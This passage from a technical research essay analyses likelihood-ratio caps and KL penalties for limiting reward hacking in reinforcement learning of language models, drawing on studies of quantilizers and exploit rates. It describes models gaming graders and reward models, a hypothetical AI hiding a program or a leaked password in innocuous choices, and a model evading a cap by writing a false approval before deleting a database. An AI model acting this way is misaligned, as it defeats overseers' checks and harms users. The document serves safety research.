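A cap of k on the likelihood ratio allows an accuracy at least as high as the base model's pass@k. A system that draws k responses from the base model and returns a correct one whenever it has one reaches this accuracy, and its likelihood ratio is at most k. The cap usually allows higher accuracy than this, because if the base model solves a problem with probability p, a policy under the cap can solve it with probability k · p, up to 100%.

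By this reasoning, a cap of 256 would have allowed at least 69.1% accuracy on the test problems above, more than twice what any of the runs achieved. That accuracy isn't a realistic target for a trained model, because the imagined system is told which answers are correct. Even so, the cap would not have been the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

We can also put a lower bound on the cap. A policy under a cap of M can be at most M times as accurate as the base model on average, so M must be at least the ratio of the policy's accuracy to the base model's. The next table gives both bounds for ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. For *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 16,384 responses per puzzle from ProRL and its base model. The last column gives the smallest tested k at which the base model's pass@k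 matched ProRL's accuracy on one attempt.

| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Cap must be at least | Cap that is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 4 | 16 |
| Palindrome generation | 15% | 92% | 6 | 64 |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 6 | 64 |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 7 | 64 |
| Graph coloring, hard | 12% | 96% | 8 | 1,024 |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | unknown | 4,096 |

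On most of these tasks, some policy with a modest cap could match the trained model. ProRL itself may exceed these ratios on individual responses, because small changes compound over a long text.

A smaller result also supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterward, judged by its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled answers from the model before training, it solved an average of 23.5% of the problems in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

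The estimates are less informative for problems that the base model never solves. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is below about 0.037% with 95% confidence. Raising the success rate to 50% would then take a cap of at least 1,400, but the sample gives no upper bound on the cap needed.

#### Why trained models lose solutions

Wu and colleagues also counted which problems each model could solve within a fixed number of samples. The second version of ProRL still solved 2,388 of the problems the base model could solve, but it lost 175 and gained only 48 new ones. Every model they tested lost more problems than it gained, although a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 23 and gained 8.

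A KL penalty doesn't have to cause these losses. Wu and colleagues show that with a pass-or-fail reward, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so pass@k can't fall. Pass@k also can't fall under a cap if the best policy raises all correct responses by the same factor. But real training updates one network from a limited number of samples, and making some correct responses more likely can make others less likely.

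A developer can't count on a small KL penalty to preserve what the base model could do. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. That was a single setting, so it doesn't show that KL penalties generally reduce variety.

### Evidence of new abilities

Several replies to Yue and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at large k. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found this for 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on Zebra Puzzle, a synthetic logic task that is probably rare in pretraining data. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its trained 32-billion-parameter model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested.

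*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Ordinary mathematics and code benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because base models have already seen a lot of similar material.

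*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason why the second condition matters. GRPO compares the rewards within a group of responses to the same problem. If all of them fail, they get the same reward and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With 16 responses per problem, a skill that appears once in 10,000 tries gives a useful signal in only 0.16% of groups.

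Their method finds problems near this edge, trains the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumes reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's examples supplied part of the new ability, so this gain isn't evidence about reward training alone. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its own base at every k.

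In the largest experiment, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter pretrained model, without human-written solutions to imitate. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage of training and 92.5% after the second.

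Tang and colleagues used a weak KL penalty in the first stage and reset its reference to the latest model every 400 steps. In a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed without the penalty. They dropped it in the second stage because they thought it would restrict exploration unnecessarily. Scores were higher in the second stage, but we can't use them to measure how much the penalty had reduced capability, because the team also changed the loss function and retrained the base model on the first stage's best solutions between the two stages.

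Even a small cap may allow a rise in pass@k at large k. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, its pass@256 is 23%. Raising the success rate to one in 100, which a cap of 10 allows, lifts pass@256 to 92%. The tasks that need a large cap are those where the model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding reliably, such as graph coloring with 20 vertices.

On this evidence, a cap in the hundreds to low thousands would allow most of the measured improvement on short problems with checkable answers. Most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models trained for longer may learn more behaviors that their base model almost never produces, so the case for a looser limit is stronger for them.

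### Carey's experiments with quantilizers

All the evidence so far concerns what a capped policy could do. In 2019 Carey trained quantilizers and measured their performance on three tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, while the true reward included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

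Carey's base distribution was human play, recorded in 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. He compared it with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a standard reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The reinforcement-learning agents all hacked their rewards. One parked the car on the right-hand hill, another leaned forward and fell over, and the third trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents on all three tasks.

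The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation than against the reward maximizers. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true when the baselines are the reward maximizers but not when the baseline is imitation.

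The theory had predicted a different pattern. Video Pinball was the only task where the proxy could overrate behavior but never underrate it, so quantilizing had a guarantee only there. Carey points out that the networks learned from samples of human play and only approximated the ideal quantilizer. The amount of data may have mattered a great deal. The top 1% of the Hopper attempts is about 38 examples, and the top 10% of the Video Pinball attempts is also 38, although Video Pinball is a much more complicated game.

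The paper also reports its settings inconsistently. The methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but a figure caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the best result is at 0.01. With five training runs per setting and simple networks, the experiments are decent evidence that staying close to human play avoids gross reward hacking, but weak evidence that a quantilizer can also improve on the behavior it starts from.

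## Long responses, repeated decisions and successive training rounds

Because token ratios multiply, a cap of 1.01 on each token allows a ratio of about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response, and a cap of 2 allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Ratios also multiply when an agent makes many decisions and when developers train a model in several rounds.

### Caps on tokens and on whole responses

A developer who limited each token's likelihood ratio would have to set the limit at about 1.007 to keep every 1,000-token response within a total cap of 1,000. This would prevent almost all learning. A word with a probability of 10% could rise only to 10.07%, even if that word decided whether the answer was right. Raising that word alone to 50% would give the whole response a ratio of 5, far below the cap.

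Looser per-token caps can limit exploits that depend on one rare token, but not those that take many ordinary choices. If an exploit depends on a single token that the base model writes one time in a million, a per-token cap of 2 limits it to two in a million. If an exploit instead takes 20 choices in a row, each of which the base model makes half the time, the base model still completes it only about once in a million responses, but the same cap lets the trained model complete it every time. A cap of 2 on the whole response would limit both exploits to about two in a million.

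### Many small improvements

Whole-response caps have the opposite problem. Suppose a long program requires 100 independent choices, and the base model gets each one right 50% of the time. Training that raises this to 99% makes a fully correct program 1.98¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁹, times as likely. The KL divergence is 100 × (0.99·ln 1.98 + 0.01·ln 0.02), or about 64 nats. A policy whose errors weren't independent could reach the same average accuracy with a cap of about 10²⁸, but that is also impractical.

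The next table gives the highest accuracy per choice that each limit allows, and the KL divergence needed to reach 99%.

| Number of choices | Cap of 1,000 | KL budget of 6.9 nats | Nats needed for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 6.4 |
| 100 | 67% | 68% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 56% | 637 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 51.9% | 6,371 |

A fixed limit of either kind therefore blocks modest improvements spread over a long response. To allow them, a KL budget has to grow in proportion to the number of choices, and a cap has to grow exponentially with that number. But a policy needs only 13.8 nats to use a one-in-a-million exploit every time, so neither a budget of 64 nats nor a cap of 10²⁸ protects against it.

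As estimated earlier, a cap in the hundreds to low thousands should still be enough for most short problems. Success on these is a single event, and a policy can achieve it by making every correct response more likely by the same factor. This approach fails when the base model almost never gets all the parts of a task right at once.

Trained models can move very far from their base even on ordinary tasks. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared policies at KL divergences of 50 to 200 nats. At 50 nats, some response must be at least e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely as it was before training.

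### Quantilizing repeated decisions

Taylor used two simple games to show what happens when a quantilizer makes several decisions. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base policy chooses the number uniformly at random.

A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats the games separately picks a number above 0.875 both times. One that treats them as a single decision picks from the top eighth of all pairs, meaning pairs that sum to at least 1.5. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base policy causes harm one time in 64. The separate quantilizer causes it every time (64 times the base rate), while the joint quantilizer causes it one time in eight (8 times the base rate).

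The developer could keep the pair within a cap of 8 by giving each game a cap of √8, or about 2.8. The average total score would then be 1.65, compared with 1.67 for the joint quantilizer. With more games, dividing the cap this way loses more of the possible gain. Over 100 games with an overall cap of 1,000, each game gets a cap of 1.07, which raises the average number from 0.50 to 0.53. Quantilizing all 100 games together would raise it to about 0.60.

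Taylor also considered assuming that the total harm is the sum of a separate harm from each game. Quantilizing a game with q = 1/8 multiplies its expected harm by at most 8, so the expected total also rises by at most a factor of 8, however many games there are. This assumption would solve the problem of the 100 choices, because each choice has a ratio of at most 1.98. The expected total harm would therefore less than double, even though the ratio for the whole program is 5 × 10²⁹.

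The additive assumption can fail badly, as Taylor showed with a hypothetical stock-trading AI. Every minute the AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base policy does each half the time. Another computer happens to record the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the AI's trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, each trade has a ratio of only 2, so the additive assumption implies at most twice the base policy's harm. But the harm comes entirely from the correlation between individually harmless trades, and the ratio for the whole sequence is 2 to the power of a million.

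More plausibly, a model could leak a 100-bit password by choosing between two equally natural synonyms 100 times. Taylor's intuition was still that quantilizing decisions separately is usually safe, and she left open whether some condition on costs could allow it while ruling out cases like the trading program.

Even a cap on whole responses assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from each response, because a deployed model gives millions of responses. The bound of M · k applies to the average harm per response, so it doesn't cover a plan that a model carries out across many conversations, each of which looks harmless. A developer who uses a cap always has to decide how much behavior to count as one decision.

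### Decisions that affect later decisions

In Taylor's games, the first choice has no effect on the second, but an agent's early actions usually determine which situations it faces later. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to this case using a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state.

Kosoy assumes that hidden harm depends on the states the agent visits. Let d(s) be the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in state s, and let d0(s) be the base policy's. If the base policy's average hidden harm is at most k, the best guarantee comes from the policy that maximizes

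Σ d(s) · r(s) − k · max d(s)/d0(s),

where the maximum is over all states. This is the earlier formula, average proxy reward minus M · k, with M now the largest ratio of time spent in any state.

A cap on states blocks the exploit that takes 20 ordinary choices if the state records that the exploit is complete. A cap of 2 then limits the time spent in that state to twice the base policy's share, no matter how ordinary the steps were. The same cap also allows the improvement on 100 separate choices, as long as the state records only the current choice.

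An agent may have to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't always spend all its time in the states with the highest reward. When the weight on later rewards falls by a constant factor with each step, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. The shares d(s) and the cap M enter the problem linearly, so linear programming can solve it. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, while an earlier result covered only approximate solutions.

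The algorithm is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with length if the state is the text written so far. The algorithm also needs to know how the environment responds to every action.

The definition of the state also determines which harms the guarantee covers. If the trading AI's state includes only the current share price and the latest trade, the guarantee does not cover the program hidden in the sequence of trades. If the state includes every past trade, the guarantee covers the program, but the relevant ratio is again 2 to the power of a million.

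### Estimating ratios over long sequences

Longer responses also make a cap harder to check, because errors in the token probabilities accumulate. Suppose the software gets each token's log-ratio wrong by 0.01 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, random errors mostly cancel and leave a total error of about 0.3 nats. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to 10 nats, which puts the likelihood ratio off by a factor of 22,000, too much for checking a cap of 1,000. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, that adding up logarithms doesn't guarantee that the errors will cancel.

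It is even harder to predict one policy's behavior from another's responses by weighting them with likelihood ratios, as Prinster and colleagues do to choose a clipping threshold. If the ratios at each step are independent and the χ² divergence for one step is c, Chen and colleagues show that the average squared weight after T steps is

(1 + c)^T.

With c = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, this is about 21,000. As a rough rule, 21,000 responses from the old policy carry as much information as one from the new policy. With 10,000 tokens, it is about 10⁴³. On long responses, Prinster and colleagues' method would therefore need far more calibration data or have to keep the new policy very close to the safe policy.

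One step can also make the whole ratio infinite, which exceeds any finite cap. This happens if the base model's sampling settings discard unlikely tokens and the trained model uses one of them. Responses that avoid the discarded tokens can still have finite ratios, so Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that such a gap makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no responses in common.

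### Training in rounds

Developers sometimes train a model in several rounds and cap each round's likelihood ratio relative to the latest model instead of the original. With a cap of 100 per round, a response can become 100 times as likely after one round, 10,000 times as likely after two and a million times as likely after three. An exploit that appeared in one in a million of the original model's responses could then appear in every response. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% in each round reaches this million-fold limit exactly if the proxy stays the same, because the top 1% of the top 1% of the top 1% is the top millionth.

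The effect of training with a KL penalty also compounds over rounds. The first round's optimum multiplies the base probabilities by exp(r/β), up to a constant, and each later round multiplies them by the same factor again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the optimum after k rounds is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the sorting example with β = 2, four rounds give the following results.

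| Round | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original base (nats) | Tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | – | 0 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 15.6% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.50 | 38.5% | −1.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.70 | 65.9% | −3.33 |

Each of the four rounds moves the model at most 0.19 nats from the previous one, and the moves sum to 0.63 nats, but the final model is 2.70 nats from the base. This is possible because the KL divergences of successive rounds don't add up to a limit on the total, although caps on the likelihood ratio in each round do multiply to a known limit.

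#### Why developers reset the reference

Developers usually reset the reference to improve capability. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during prolonged reinforcement learning, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. The team therefore reset the reference to a recent copy of the model several times over eight training runs, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

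*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for resets. In its example, the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Standard training first makes that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the optimal response from becoming rare. With a strong penalty and regular resets, training can reach the optimum through a series of small moves.

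In that argument, success means a high score on the same reward that training maximizes. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, resets make the exploit easier to reach.

#### Whether resets cause more reward hacking

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts, with a separate reward model standing in for true reward. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three models also improved, and the third got slightly worse. The advantage over a weaker fixed penalty, mentioned in the introduction, appeared only in true reward. Several rounds at β = 0.3 and one run at β = 0.06 reached about the same proxy reward, as the formula predicts. Two training methods with the same optimum can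 therefore produce quite different models. But on a second task, resets beat a fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes.

Wolf and colleagues ran four training rounds with a 410-million-parameter model, collecting new preference data and retraining the reward model each time. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the model overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model each time was the most robust choice, although it limited how much the policy could gain from further optimization.

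The difference may come from how far the policy moved within each round. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty, so a policy could already be exploiting the reward badly by the time it became the starting point for the next round. The summarization experiments used a stronger penalty, although the reward scales differ, so the two penalties aren't directly comparable. Neither experiment provides much evidence about very rare exploits, which would hardly affect an average score.

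A developer who wants a guarantee should restart each round from the original model and carry over only the improved reward model, or clip the final model against the original when sampling. If the developer instead continues from the latest model, the caps multiply, so three rounds with a cap of 10 each would keep the likelihood ratio to the original model within 1,000.

### Possible repairs

To accommodate long responses, the cap can grow with length, for example by limiting the average log-ratio per token. This allows many small improvements and is reasonable when harm is spread over a response, as with minor factual errors. It gives little protection when the harm depends on one act, because a model could loosen the cap on that act by writing a longer response. If the average is capped at ln 1.01 per token, a one-token exploit that the base model uses once in a million responses could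 appear in 2% of 1,000-token responses and in every 2,000-token response.

Another approach is to cap only the decisions that could do serious damage. An agent might write thousands of tokens but run only five commands with lasting effects. A cap of 3 on each command would limit the combined ratio for all five to 243 and leave the model free to change its wording. But the developer has to know in advance which decisions matter, and the cap would not cover harm such as the leaked password.

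The model could also get around such a cap by changing the text that comes before a command. Suppose the base model hardly ever deletes a database, but does so half the time after writing that the owner has approved the deletion. If training teaches the model to write that sentence, deletions become much more common even though their probability after the sentence hasn't changed. The ratio for the deletion is still 1, so the cap has no effect on it.

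A cap on outcomes closes this loophole by limiting how often each outcome occurs, whatever text leads to it. If harm depends only on the outcome, and no outcome becomes more than M times as common as under the base model, the expected harm is at most M times the base model's. Kosoy's limit on states is a cap of this kind. Capping outcomes seems the most promising of the three repairs for agents, because many different texts can lead to the same harmful outcome.

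However, it gives up the protection that Taylor's cost constraint offers against unforeseen harms. The probability of an outcome is also hard to measure. Computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every text that leads to the outcome, so in practice the developer has to estimate it by counting how often the outcome occurs in sample runs. To be 95% confident that an outcome occurs less than once in 100,000 runs, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without seeing it. That may be practical for short coding problems, but not for agents that work for days at a time.

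A developer could train a second network to search for a harm score that is low on average under the base model but high under the trained one, instead of listing outcomes by hand. The cap would then cover any harm the network can learn to recognize, but the network would probably miss a program hidden in a million stock trades.

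## When the base model is not a safe reference

If the base model uses an exploit with probability p, a cap of M lets the trained model use it with probability up to M·p. Once M·p reaches 1, the cap no longer limits the exploit. A KL budget stops limiting it at ln(1/p) nats. If the exploit appears in one of every 50 base model responses, a cap of 50 or a KL budget of about 3.9 nats allows the trained model to use it in every response.

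### Exploit rates before reward training

The cleanest measurements come from exploits that researchers planted themselves. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. The last two columns show the most a cap would have allowed.

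| Rewarded word | Rate before training | Steps to reach 50% | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 3.1% | 31% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 4.7% | 47% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 16% | 100% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 78% | 100% |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect conclude that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, but the experiment didn't test very rare ones. A run of 100 steps with 128 responses each has only about a 1% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit even once at its base rate. The low rates are also uncertain. All six are multiples of one in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single response.

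A low starting rate isn't enough to predict when an exploit will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes, such as a test function that the model could replace with its own. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled responses hacked. A model with a higher initial rate sometimes reached that point later, and sampling more responses per prompt could make it happen earlier. Exploits came to dominate even though the runs used a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 by default. An enforced cap limits an exploit's rate to M·p under any training recipe, so the starting rate p matters more to a developer who uses a cap than to one who doesn't.

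p is hard to measure when it is small. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on exploits, with hints about the loopholes in the prompts. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited a loophole in about 3 in 10,000 attempts. EleutherAI also estimated this rate with fewer samples, by starting the model's reasoning with text that encouraged an exploit and then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The estimate was 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times too low. A developer who trusted it would expect a cap of 1,000 to limit exploits to 3 in a million attempts, but the cap would allow them in 29% of attempts.

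The estimate failed because many early exploits looked accidental. Of the 56 exploits that the researchers found at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5% came after reasoning that contained no exploit-related words. They saw no examples of four kinds of exploit until even later.

The reference model's hacking rate also depends on the task. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), all the models rarely hacked on one coding benchmark before reinforcement learning, but one of them hacked 23% of the time on another benchmark, School of Reward Hacks. A cap of 4.4 would let that model hack on the second benchmark every time. Models that have had extensive reward training can hack more often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. With such an agent as the reference, even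 a cap of 1.8 would not limit the average hacking rate. Telling the agents to produce valid work lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can make a reference less safe without noticeably raising its exploit rate. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a flawed grader during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on data in which about 1% of examples showed cheating. These models still began reinforcement learning with exploit rates near zero, but nearly all the larger ones learned to exploit the grader within 100 steps, and two ended above 96%. The exception was Llama 3.1-8B, whose rate stayed near zero.

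### Imitating people who would never use the exploit

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training the base model only on people who never cheat isn't enough to avoid these problems. The training examples don't fully determine what those people would do in a new situation, so the model has to give some probability to behavior they would never show. An optimizer can then amplify that behavior.

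The theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts by taking a weighted average over every possible program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Each program's weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicts the data. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x.

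Suppose the imitator has watched trusted people act, and then some event E happens for the first time. Theorem 1 states that for any reward function U and any achievable target v, there is a policy whose expected reward from then on exceeds v and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits.

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant covering a few lines of extra code. The theorem as printed divides this sum by log 2, but the proof gives Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats. The bound does not depend on how trustworthy the demonstrators were.

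The proof pairs every program in the imitator with a modified copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the reward-seeking policy. The copy needs at most Δ extra bits to describe E, the reward and the target, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Data seen before E doesn't change this ratio, because the two programs predict it equally well. When E happens, the copies together therefore still hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight.

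More demonstrations help only by including more of the simple events, so that the events still unprecedented take longer to describe. This happens extremely slowly, because even reaching a new time step is an unprecedented event, and some very distant time steps have short descriptions, such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also save its KL budget by copying the imitator until a simple unprecedented event occurs.

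#### Whether a cap escapes the theorem

The share reserved for the reward-seeking policy limits more than the KL divergence. If π is that policy, then for every sequence of actions y,

imitator(y) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(y).

So the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2^Δ, and a cap of 2^Δ or more allows the policy in full. A tighter cap of M still allows a mixture that follows the policy with probability M · 2^−Δ.

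| Δ (bits) | Imitator's reserved share | Allowed by a cap of 1,000 | Allowed by 6.9 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in a thousand | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 55% |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 21% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 10% |

A cap therefore keeps its advantage over a KL budget on rare behavior, but the figures in the table are minimums. The imitator may give the bad policy more than the reserved share, because other programs can also predict that policy.

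The cap in this argument also covers the agent's whole future, and a strict cap on a sequence that long prevents most learning. In the earlier example of a program with 100 independent choices, training raised the likelihood ratio to 5 × 10²⁹. If Δ were 100, a cap set at that ratio would let an agent follow the bad policy 39% of the time.

Nobody knows what Δ would be for a real language model, or whether the idea applies to one. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and neural networks only loosely resemble it. But the central point, that data can't determine what demonstrators would do in circumstances they never faced, doesn't depend on this idealization.

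### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, was the reference for the KL limit and also wrote the student's lines. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent tried to maximize the total over 256 tokens.

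The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. It was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent never learned. They switched to a network design that limited the agent to a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the teacher used most of them to move toward the same behavior.

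Most of the agent's KL divergence from the base model came from the first few exchanges. After several silent turns, the base model also assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When the conversation was twice as long but the total KL budget was the same, silence became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. Lower divergence per token therefore did not mean more normal behavior.

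GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won.

| Judged to be | 20 nats against base | 10 nats against base | 20 nats against 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates. This seems likely, but they didn't measure how often real teachers behave this way.

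The experiment shows an optimizer finding a simple pattern to which a predictive model still assigns non-negligible probability, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem's bad policy has a short description because it maximizes a simple reward. The conversations also involved no unprecedented event. The sample was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

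They didn't test a cap either. If Mixtral falls into the silent pattern in one conversation in 22,000, a cap of 1,000 on the likelihood ratio would have limited the pattern to about 4.5% of conversations.

### How errors carry over from the trusted policy

A developer who uses an imitator as the reference really wants the trained model to stay close to the trusted people. With likelihood ratios, this works in two steps. If the base model never makes a response more than M₁ times as likely as the trusted policy does, and the trained model stays within a cap of M₂ relative to the base, then

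trained(y) ≤ M₂ · base(y) ≤ M₂ · M₁ · trusted(y).

With M₁ = 5 and M₂ = 10, the trained model takes any given action at most 50 times as often as the trusted people do. The bounds from successive training rounds multiply in the same way.

KL(trained‖trusted) can be infinite even when KL(trusted‖base) and KL(trained‖base) are both small. Suppose the trusted people never delete a database, and the base model does so 1% of the time but otherwise acts as they do. Then KL(trusted‖base) is only about 0.01 nats. If the trained model is identical to the base model, KL(trained‖base) is zero. But KL(trained‖trusted) is infinite, because the trained model sometimes deletes a database and the trusted people never do.

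The problem here is the first step, from the trusted policy to the base model. If that step satisfied a ratio cap of M₁, a KL budget of K in the second step, from the base model to the trained model, would be enough to keep the trained model within K + ln M₁ nats of the trusted policy. Replacing the KL budget with a ratio cap in the second step does not fix a failure in the first.

Ordinary training doesn't cap the first link. Training a model to predict text minimizes KL(trusted‖base), which is an average over what the trusted people wrote. The model is heavily penalized for giving too little probability to something they do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they would never do. Moving one millionth of the probability onto a disastrous action raises the training loss by about a millionth of a nat, which no developer would notice.

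More data reduces this excess probability in familiar situations, but only gradually. A simple Bayesian rule assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an action that has never occurred in n demonstrations. After a million demonstrations in the same situation, that is about one in a million, and a cap of 1,000 would still allow the action about one time in a thousand. In a new situation n is zero, so the rule gives the action a probability of 1/2 and the same cap doesn't limit it at all.

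### Taking the lowest probability across several models

Several proposed remedies use more than one model and treat a response as suspect if only some of the models assign it a high probability. Suppose three models answer the same prompt and one of them has learned an exploit, but the developer doesn't know which.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Average of lowest two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
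| A | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.601 |

Choosing one of the three models at random and sampling from it gives the exploit 23% of the time. A reference that instead uses the lowest probability any of the three gives each response is safe even if only one model is good, because it never exceeds that model's probabilities. But these lowest probabilities add up to 0.301, so a system that follows them exactly has to decline to answer the other 70% of the time.

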